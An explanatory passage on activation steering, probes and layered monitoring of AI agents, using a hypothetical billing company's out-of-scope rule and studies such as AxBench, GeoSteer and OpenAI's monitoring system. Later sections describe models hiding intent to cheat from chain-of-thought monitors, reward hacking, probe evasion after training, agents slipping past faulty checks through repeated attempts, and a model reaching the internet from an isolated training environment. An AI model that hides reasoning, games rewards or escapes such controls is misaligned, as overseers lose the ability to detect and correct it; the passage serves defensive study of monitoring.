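Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the company wanted a model to express more doubt. The doubtful examples give (3, 1) and (5, 1), with an average of (4, 1). The confident ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 1). Subtracting the confident average from the doubtful one gives the steering vector, (2, 0). The second number varies between examples, but it is unrelated to doubt and cancels out.

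Suppose the first number is the model's score for writing "Wait" next, and the second is its score for the word that would normally come next. The model writes whichever word has the higher score.

| Strength | At the start of a sentence, where "So" would be ordinary | After "3 + 4 =", where "7" would be ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | (2, 3), writes "So" | (1, 8), writes "7" |
| α = 1 | (4, 3), writes "Wait" | (3, 8), writes "7" |
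| α = 4 | (10, 3), writes "Wait" | (9, 8), writes "Wait" |

At a strength of 1, the model hesitates where a person might, but at 4 it writes "3 + 4 = Wait". The added vector is now large enough to outweigh the information about the sum, which has stayed the same size. The problem is worse in real models because each layer first rescales the activation to a roughly fixed size. If the next layer scales these activations to length one, the second number falls from 0.99 without steering to 0.66 at a strength of 4.

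*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two open Gemma models and found that, for every method, stronger steering made the responses follow the user's instructions less well.

The choice of layer matters because activations represent different things at different layers. Early activations mostly describe the current token, while the last ones nearly determine the next word. When a vector is added in the middle, the many remaining layers can turn it into a change of plan, but a vector added at the end can do little except raise the scores of certain words.

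### Steering towards backtracking and uncertainty

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to habits of reasoning. They used three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, its much larger reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks, including logic problems, spatial puzzles and questions about probability. GPT-4o labelled the passages in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge.

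To get the backtracking vector, the researchers averaged the activations over the backtracking passages and subtracted the average for the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage, where the model switches into the behaviour. They then estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the next-token predictions, and picked the layer with the largest effect, leaving out early layers that mostly represented individual tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this was layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours.

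On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally increased the share of the text that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share, compared with the unsteered model. Steering can therefore control how the models reason in writing. But the measure counts backtracking wherever it occurs, so a model that abandoned a correct solution would score as high as one that abandoned a mistake.

A vector that merely promoted the word "Wait" might also pass this test, and the transcoder study described earlier found features that do little more than that. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined this possibility. The researchers took a backtracking vector from the activations of a base model, before any training in reasoning, and adding it to the reasoning version caused backtracking. The logit lens showed that this vector didn't directly raise the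 scores of words associated with backtracking. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less effectively. The successful vector must therefore work through the computation in the layers that follow, although that computation could still amount to a habit of hesitating.

### Steering towards better reasoning

More backtracking isn't always an improvement, so other researchers have tried to steer towards good reasoning directly. Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026), in *GeoSteer*, had a language model write sound and flawed solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K and give each partial solution a quality score from 0 to 1. They ran these solutions through the model they wanted to steer and trained a small network *R* to predict the score from a compressed version *f*(**h**) of its activations. During use, software finds the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and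 moves the activation a fixed distance β that way:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \beta\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} R(f(\mathbf{h})).$$

An ordinary steering vector is the same at every step, but **g** depends on the current activation.

They tested four Qwen3 models on GSM8K, with the unsteered models as the baseline, and reported average gains of 0.9 points in accuracy and 4.5 points in reasoning quality. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the model and the strength:

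| Accuracy (%) | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.0 | 82.3 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| β = 10 | 60.0 | 82.9 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| β = 150 | 50.9 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| β = 300 | 28.7 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 91.3 |

The reported averages match the results of picking the steering strength that did best on the test problems, separately for each model and each measure. No single strength used for all four models raises average accuracy by more than 0.1 points. A company has to choose the strength before it sees the cases its model will handle, so it should expect smaller gains than those reported.

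The quality figure is also weaker than it sounds. GPT-4o compared steered and unsteered solutions to the same problem, and the 4.5 points are the average difference between how often it preferred the steered solution and how often it preferred the unsteered one. It seldom preferred either one, choosing the steered solution in 8.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 1.5% for the largest model at β = 150. GPT-4o was also instructed to treat a correct final answer as the most important criterion, so the figure partly measures accuracy again. The network's own quality scores were similar for solutions with right and wrong final answers, which Kazama and colleagues take to mean that the scores capture local coherence rather than correctness.

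Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG) starts from correct answers instead of examples of good text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, introduced it to find the individual numbers in an activation, or the individual autoencoder features, that help a model reach the right result. The model attempts each problem, and every attempt receives a value *A* that is positive if it turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. With zero as the starting point, the score for component *i* is

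$$\text{IPG}_i = \sum_t h_{t,i}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\!\left[A_t\,\frac{\partial \log P(a_t \mid s_t;\, u\,\mathbf{h}_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\right]du,$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the token written at step *t* and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the text before it. The derivative measures how much a small increase in the component would raise the probability of that token. Multiplying by *A* counts this in the component's favour when the attempt was good and against it when the attempt was bad. The integral averages the result as *u* scales the activation up from zero to its actual size, because the effect at a single point can be misleading. The researchers then multiply the highest-scoring components by a factor γ. A factor of zero removes them, and a factor above one amplifies them.

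Removing the selected features from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B cut its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%. Removing random features cut it only to 59.8%. On ordinary instructions, removing the selected features did slightly less harm than removing random ones. This is good evidence that the model relies on these features specifically for mathematics.

Amplifying the components gave smaller effects. The researchers compared IPG with several alternatives, including a control vector, which, like **v**, comes from contrasting examples. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

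| Accuracy (%) | Unsteered | Random components | Control vector | IPG | IPG on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GPQA | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
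| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 23.2 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

IPG on autoencoder features did best or tied for best in every row, but some of the larger gains are less impressive than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers. GPQA questions have four options, and both unsteered models did about as well as guessing. On Llama, amplifying random components raised the GPQA score to 27.8%, slightly more than plain IPG did. The gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 are more believable but modest, at one to three points.

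### Inputs on which steering works backwards

A positive average can hide many inputs on which steering did the opposite of what its users wanted. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, therefore measured the effect on each input. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as honesty. For each question they computed

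$$m = \text{score of the answer with the behaviour} - \text{score of the other answer}, \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

For about a third of all questions, Δ*m* was negative, so steering made the wanted answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. An average can hide this. For example, if steering adds 2 to *m* on two thirds of the questions and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average effect is +1. A negative Δ*m* doesn't always change the model's answer, so these figures don't mean that a third of the answers got worse.

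Two measurements predicted which behaviours would steer well. The first was how closely the differences between paired positive and negative examples pointed in the same direction. Suppose two pairs differ by (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their average, (2, 0), describes neither pair well. The second was how cleanly the positive and negative examples separated along the steering vector. Both measurements come from the data used to build the vector, so a company could reject a poor candidate before testing it on an agent. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of the same work, concludes that some behaviours are too complicated for a single direction to represent.

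Better training prompts may not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing them, and although the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, none was clearly more effective than the others. They also cite earlier findings that vectors can fail on prompts that differ from those used to produce them. This would affect the billing company's agent, whose sessions vary greatly in length and content.

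These experiments used one model from 2023 and multiple-choice questions, so the proportion of one third may not hold for current agents. But steering has also been unreliable with other models and methods. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

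### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering can also change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) sets out a way to measure this. The researchers first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour before the text falls apart. They then steer behaviour *i* at increasing strengths and record how much every other behaviour *j* changes:

$$C_{ij} = \text{average change in behaviour } j \text{ per unit of strength when steering behaviour } i.$$

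The result is a table with one row for each steering vector. For a vector meant to make the billing agent ask for permission, the row might show that the agent also refuses permitted work more often, or agrees more readily with a user who is wrong. The researchers test each behaviour on prompts that give it a chance to appear, because a set of maths problems would not reveal a new tendency to flatter.

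*SteeringSafety* (2025) illustrates what such a table can contain. Its researchers used five methods to steer three models, targeting one of three safety-related properties each time, and measured the effects on other properties. Of 990 changes in properties they had not targeted, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, and made up 84.3% of the total when the researchers squared each change to give large ones more weight. A company therefore can't assume that side effects will roughly cancel out.

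### Moving a vector to another model

A steering vector from one model has no meaning in an unrelated model, because the same position in the two models' activations can stand for different things. Steering is more likely to transfer between models that share part of their training. The backtracking vector from a base model worked in its reasoning version, and Li, Zhang and colleagues had a similar result with IPG. They found components in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and amplified the same ones in a related model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.0% on GSM8K, from 60.6% to 63.8% on MATH-500, and from 16.7% to 30.0% (five problems to nine) on AIME 2024. They reported no test of random components in this second model, although amplifying random components in the first model had added two AIME problems to its score.

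Components can also transfer between tasks. Steering the components that IPG selected on maths problems raised Qwen's accuracy on a programming test from 11.6% to 21.3%, while the best alternative reached 15.2%.

A company still needs to test steering after it updates a model, because a vector may still point the right way in the new version but need a different strength. In the GeoSteer experiments, a strength of 300 helped the model with 1.7 billion parameters but cut the accuracy of the smallest model in the same family by more than half.

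### Comparison with prompts and inserted text

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do. *AxBench* tested this with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that a model had to work into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the request and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

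$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero in any category makes the whole score zero. An answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores zero. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | Not tested |
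| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages, **v** | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe direction, **w** | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. The probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose the positive examples are (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (3, 3). A probe with weights (1, −1) separates them perfectly, because subtracting the second number removes variation that both groups share. But the groups have the same average second number, so the difference between their averages is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would lower the second number for no reason. The company should therefore build a separate vector for steering instead of reusing the probe's weights.

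The low score for sparse autoencoders was partly due to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B through autoencoder features came close to the fine-tuning score. It still scored lower than prompting, whose scores also rose, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. They describe feature steering as "an exercise in *controlled* damage of the subject model" and consider it more useful in research than in production.

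Both studies tested whether a concept appeared in an answer, so they don't show which method is better at changing reasoning. A fair baseline for that is inserting text into the chain of thought. Where Venhoff and colleagues add a backtracking vector, someone could write "Wait, let me check that" and let the model continue. Before the agent's tool call, the billing company could insert "The customer database is not on my list, so I should ask first." Inserting text doesn't require access to activations, and anyone who reads the log can see what the company did.

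The main experiments on steering reasoning leave out this comparison. Venhoff and colleagues compared steered models with unsteered ones, as did Kazama and colleagues. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared IPG mainly with other changes to activations. So these experiments don't show that steering is necessary to get the effects.

A model can ignore inserted text, as models often ignored edited steps in the experiments by Somov and colleagues. A user may also be able to talk a model out of following a prompt. Steering might work better in these cases because it doesn't depend on the model following text. A company could test this by tuning the inserted text and the steering vector until each makes the agent ask for permission equally often, then comparing the side effects.

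### Steering a model with 70 billion parameters

Adding a vector takes little compute, whatever the model's size. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers in each activation, so steering one layer adds about 16,000 operations per token to the roughly 140 billion the model already needs. The system in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* ran this model on a single machine with four graphics cards, generating about 20 tokens per second while recording activations from every layer.

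The same paper reports that steering worked best at layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 80 layers. It measured how steering changed the model's choice between answers A and B in questions about topics such as power-seeking. The preference for the target answer rose steadily with steering strength. At deeper layers, the same shift required steering more than ten times as strong.

These figures need confirmation, because one table caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results, and another table lists results for layers 35 and 62 of a model that has only 32 layers. It is still plausible that steering can run at this scale, because it adds so little computation. But the results don't show that steering changes a large model's reasoning, because the task was to choose between two labels, which takes a single token.

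### What "steerable" requires of a rule

Suppose the company has settled on the vector, layer and strength, and now tests its agent on 100 cases that call for permission. The agent asks in 40 of them without steering and in 70 with it. Steering could have corrected 30 cases and made none worse, or corrected 50 and caused the agent to stop asking in 20. In those 20, the company's own safeguard would have caused the breach. Measuring a rule's success rate therefore requires running every case with and without steering and counting the changes in each direction. Each case needs several runs, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

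A rule also needs a limit on side effects, which the company should set before testing. The limit should cover the agent's assigned work, including permitted logins, and other behaviour that matters for safety. Ruling out a small loss in performance takes many tasks. If the agent passes about 80% of programming tasks, and the company tests the steered and unsteered versions on separate tasks, it needs about 3,000 tasks per version to measure the difference in pass rates to within two percentage points. Testing both versions on the same tasks would usually reduce that number.

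Showing that the reasoning changed, and not only the answer, is harder. The chain of thought is poor evidence, because the steered models in *Therefore I am. I Think* often invented reasons for choices that the steering had produced. A probe at the steered layer is no better. Adding α**v** changes the probe's raw score from **w** · **h** + *b* to

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v},$$

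so the reading moves by a fixed amount even if the rest of the model ignores the change. GeoSteer has a similar problem. Kazama and colleagues show a case in which the quality score jumped while the text stayed the same, and they treat this as a sign that the method controls the reasoning itself. But the method pushes activations in the direction that raises the score, so the score would probably rise in any case.

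A better test is to change the facts that the reasoning should depend on. The company could add the customer database to the list of authorised systems and run the steered agent again. If the steering made the agent reason about its scope, it should now log in without asking. If it still asks, the steering has only made it more reluctant to use databases.

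## Combining a reading and a response in a rule that runs during inference

Suppose the billing company now has a probe with a measured error rate and a steering vector that often makes its agent ask for permission. If the vector were always on, the agent would also ask before ordinary edits to the billing code. The company wants to steer only when the probe detects an out-of-scope action, so the errors of both tools affect the result.

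### Steering only when a condition holds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method for this. Adding a refusal vector made models refuse everything, harmless requests included, so they used a second vector as a switch. The behaviour vector **v** changes what the model does, and the condition vector **c** determines whether the software adds it:

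$$s = \frac{|\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{h}|}{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}\ \text{ when } s > \theta, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}\ \text{ when } s \le \theta.$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the activation and the part of it that lies along **c**, and θ is the threshold. Suppose **c** is (1, 0) and θ is 0.5. For the activation (3, 4), the part along **c** is (3, 0) and *s* is 0.6, so the software steers. For (1, 4), *s* is about 0.24, and the model runs as usual. The activation (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because *s* ignores the sign of the part along **c**. If a model represented "permitted" and "forbidden" as opposite directions, the check could not distinguish them, but an ordinary probe's score could.

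To build a condition vector for harmful requests, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They then searched for the layer, threshold and comparison (above or below the threshold) that best separated the two groups. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, this gave layer 7 and a rule to steer when the similarity was below 0.048, so a high similarity doesn't always mean that the condition holds.

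Lee and colleagues tested the result on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

| Share of prompts refused | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Llama 2 Chat, which its developer had trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering therefore gave much more permissive models about the same refusal rates without changing their weights. However, the harmless prompts were general instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. A permitted login is much more similar to a forbidden one than that instruction is to a request for hate speech, so the billing company will probably get more false alarms.

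The researchers also combined conditions into rules such as "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse". By reversing the comparison, they made a model refuse everything except one subject, and this worked even for subjects they had not used to build the vector. The billing company's list of authorised systems has the same form. But the reversed rule worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others, and billing code is not very different from a billing database.

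In this test, conditional steering mostly did better than a prompt that told the model to answer questions on one subject and refuse all others, but in *AxBench*, prompting was clearly the best way to steer. Refusal may be unusually easy to steer because chat models have already learned it.

Once the condition holds, the software keeps adding the behaviour vector for the rest of the text. This works for a single refusal, but one false alarm would leave a coding agent steered for the rest of a long session. The company should switch the vector off after each decision. It should also read the activation at an earlier layer than the one it steers, so that the steering doesn't directly alter the reading.

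*AlphaSteer* (2025) also tries to make refusal steering selective, by learning it under a null-space constraint. Such a constraint makes a learned matrix Δ return zero, or nearly zero, for a chosen set of activations. If the software adds Δ**h** instead of a fixed vector, it leaves those activations unchanged or nearly unchanged and needs no separate switch. The method still depends on which activations its builders choose, so they would have to include those from permitted logins.

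### The billing rule in numbers

With a second reviewer added, the billing company's rule could run as follows:

1. The probe reads the agent's activation just before each tool call, and the software holds the call.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the software releases the call.
3. If the score is above it, a second language model reads the call, the chain of thought and the list of authorised systems.
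4. If this reviewer also judges the call to be out of scope, the software discards it, turns on the steering vector and has the agent write its next step again.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's agents take 1,000,000 steps a day, and 100 of those steps are out of scope. The probe has a recall of 90%, the reviewer has a recall of 95%, and both have a false-positive rate of 1%. Steering corrects 70% of the out-of-scope steps that the software applies it to.

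| Steps per day | Out of scope | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | about 86 | about 100 |
| Corrected by steering | about 60 | – |

The probe has good error rates, yet fewer than 1% of its alerts are right. If *π* is the share of steps that are out of scope, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

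$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

So few alerts are right because out-of-scope steps are rare. If one step in 100 were out of scope instead of one in 10,000, about 48% of the same probe's alerts would be right. The probe's alerts therefore become less reliable as the agents' behavior improves. For half of the alerts to be right at the original rate of one in 10,000, the probe's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one permitted step in 11,000.

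The reviewer makes the alerts usable. About 46% of the cases it confirms are real, and it has to read only 10,089 steps a day. However, it also leads to a few more missed breaches.

The complete rule corrects about 60 of the 100 out-of-scope steps. The probe misses 10, the reviewer wrongly clears four or five, and steering fails on about 26. If the software paused the agent instead of steering it, the rule would stop about 86, but people would have to handle roughly 186 pauses a day. Steering also alters the agent's activations in about 100 permitted steps a day, which may have side effects. A company that can handle 186 pauses a day should therefore choose pausing over steering, or at least pause the agent whenever the steered step is still out of scope.

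### When the two tools make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two tools make independent errors, so the reviewer is as accurate on steps the probe flags as on steps in general. This is unlikely, because some permitted steps, such as a login with a password, may look suspicious to both. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain each day, and only 4% of the confirmed cases would be real. In the worst case, both tools would be wrong about the same 9,999 permitted steps, and the reviewer would remove no false alarms.

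Shared misses do less damage here. The reviewer misses five of the 100 out-of-scope steps. If all five are among the ten that the probe misses, both tools flag 90. If none are, both flag 85. The company needs to measure the reviewer's false-positive rate on steps that the probe has flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary traffic could be far too low. It should also measure steering on steps that both tools have flagged.

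The steps may not be independent either. All 100 could come from one agent that has misunderstood its task, in which case the rule might catch nearly all of them one day and almost none the next. The average would still be about 60, but it would be little help in predicting how many steps the rule would catch in a particular incident.

Reviewers may make the same mistakes as the probe because they react to how an action looks and give the rule too little weight. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* on models that judge whether a conversation breaks any rule on a written list. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the list, so the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which was built for this kind of task, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules also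 lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points. The billing company could run the same test by adding the customer database to the list of permitted systems and checking whether its reviewer approves the login.

Li and colleagues built their own reviewer, which reasons in ten latent tokens and then names the rule that the conversation broke. It ran about 11 times as fast as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and averaged 84.5% accuracy. Speed matters when a tool call can't run until the review is finished, but most of this reviewer's reasoning is unreadable, so an auditor would have only the verdict and the cited rule to examine.

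### OpenAI's layered monitoring

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a much larger system that also begins with cheap probes. NDTV Profit reports four layers:

| Layer | Tool | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The wider transcript and the purpose of the task; it can also run code in an isolated environment |
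| 3 | Automated investigation of sensitive work | Network logs, system telemetry and past incidents, compared with the transcript |

The most urgent alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts also pause the work automatically. The design suits rare events because each layer removes most of the traffic, so the next can devote more resources to each remaining case.

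OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the reviewing model because, Diario TI explains, the company is still evaluating whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. In the billing example, a 5% sample would add about 49,500 reviews a day, nearly five times as many as the probe's own alerts. It would contain one of the probe's ten daily misses about every second day, along with some 1,000 false alarms from the reviewer. This is a very inefficient way to catch individual breaches. But if the probe never detected a certain kind of breach, and that breach happened 100 times a day, about five cases would turn up in the sample every day. The company would soon learn that its probe missed this kind of breach, provided the reviewer did not miss it too.

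OpenAI's system mostly reacts to actions that have already happened. For internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a slower version in March, which reviewed sessions after they ended. The newer checks would still come too late for the billing company's rule, because the script would already have logged in to the database.

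In September, a model in a training run found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later, according to Business Today. That may be quick enough to limit the damage, but other controls are needed to prevent the first unauthorised action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists isolated environments and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring.

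For external use, however, OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The billing company would have to handle the alerts with its own staff if it bought its agent from OpenAI.

The probes may also have a smaller role than their place at the front suggests. Internal Codex traffic skips them, and NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs do too. This detail rests on a single news report, and Business Today's shorter account of the same system doesn't mention it. The reason given, "the sensitivity of the probes", is ambiguous. The probes might raise too many false alarms on this traffic, or the phrase might be a garbled reference to how sensitive the work is. AI News' *OpenAI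 uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* notes that internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, which is a good reason to watch them closely.

Skipping the probes would make sense if OpenAI can afford to have the reviewer read every step. In the billing example, the reviewer would then catch 95 of the 100 breaches instead of 86, but it would have to read a million steps a day instead of about 10,000 and would pass 9,999 false alarms to later layers. On this interpretation, OpenAI uses probes to save money on the less sensitive traffic and doesn't trust them to screen the rest. The September breach happened in a training run, so if the same arrangement applied then, the probes had no part in detecting it.

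If so, the most sensitive work depends on a reviewer that reads text, and OpenAI has found its latest model's text less informative. According to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, similar declines in future models would probably soon leave the company with "significantly reduced confidence" in its current systems' ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. If OpenAI then turned to activation monitoring, it would have to use probes for the most sensitive work, from which it now reportedly excludes them.

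### Checking written reasoning with interwhen

*interwhen* enforces rules using small programs that check each one, without reading activations or asking a reviewer for an overall judgement. A language model first writes these programs from a written rulebook. In a stricter variant, it also translates the rulebook into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proves that each program matches the corresponding Lean rule. A person then has to check only whether the Lean version has the same meaning as the original rulebook.

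While the main model reasons, the software looks for breaks, such as a blank line, the words "But wait" or a tool call. At a break, it starts a separate copy of the run and prompts the copy to list the facts that the checking programs need, while the main run continues. If a tool call already contains those facts in a fixed format, text matching is enough to extract them. If a program finds a violation, the software deletes everything the model has written since the break, inserts an explanation of the error and lets the model continue from there. After five unsuccessful corrections, it returns "No solution".

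Tool calls that change something are the exception, because the software holds them until the check is complete. The billing rule needs this timing.

The most striking result was on τ²-bench, a set of tests for agents, where interwhen raised Qwen3-30B's average completion rate over four attempts at telecom customer-service tasks from 32% to 87%. The researchers report better task quality and rule compliance on all eight sets of tasks they tried. The method can also save computation. In one application, described on the *interwhen* poster, the software stops the model once it has reached the same answer several times in a row, which cut token use by up to 55% without loss of accuracy.

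The 87% measures accuracy, not compliance. One rule in the telecom tasks requires the agent to make certain checks before it changes a customer's data plan, but the benchmark's accuracy score depends only on whether the agent makes the right change, so an agent could skip the checks and still pass. The separate compliance score matters more for rules about reasoning.

For the billing company, interwhen and the probe would detect different failures. The probe detects when the agent itself represents an action as out of scope. interwhen compares the action with the written list, so it could also catch an agent that has misread the list. But it can only check the facts it extracts. The forbidden login is inside a script, and the tool call names only the test server, so the copy of the model would have to identify every machine the script contacts. If it missed the customer database, even a perfect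 program would approve the call. The paper's guarantee that any final answer satisfies all the checks doesn't cover these extraction errors.

Repeated corrections also give an agent several chances to get past a faulty check. Suppose the extraction step misses a violation 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the agent keeps trying to reach the database. If it tries once and then again after each of five corrections, the chance that a violation gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. If an agent persists after being corrected, the company should end the session after the first or second violation.

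### Training a model against its own monitor

Training can have a similar effect on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the attempts that earn the most reward become more likely. Suppose an honest solution to a coding task earns 5 points, cheating on the tests earns 10, and developers subtract 8 whenever a monitor finds an intention to cheat in the chain of thought. Cheating openly then earns 2, less than honesty, but cheating without writing down the intention still earns 10. If the model happens to do this during training, the reward will reinforce it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it applies only to the cheating that the monitor detects.

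In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report that models often stated their plans to misbehave openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag these plans. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

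Later evidence suggests that the amount of pressure matters. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes incidents in which a developer accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought during training. After running tests, the developer was less concerned about these incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring, though nobody seems to know how much that would take. In its account of the October system, NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting rewards while hiding this in their reasoning.

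OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor for misalignment fires during training, and keeps the example in the training data. This protects the monitor, but the model still earns its reward for misconduct that the company has detected. Developers can reduce this problem by repairing the task so that cheating no longer earns a reward. Some pressure to evade the monitor may still return indirectly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training as one of the ways the company measures alignment. If staff repeatedly changed the training until the monitor raised fewer alerts, they could end up selecting for models that the monitor fails to catch, though this pressure would be much weaker than a penalty on every attempt.

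Probes may not escape the problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that Google's and Anthropic's work on probes dealt with misuse by users, and neither company's paper examined whether reinforcement learning leads models to evade probes. *The Probe Went Silent*, a personal blog post by bigsnarfdude, summarises the Obfuscation Atlas, a paper that did examine how probes fail after training. According to the post, a model's activations can change so that the probe no longer recognises the same deception. Developers can check for this by running the trained model's outputs through the original model and its probe, or by training a new probe.

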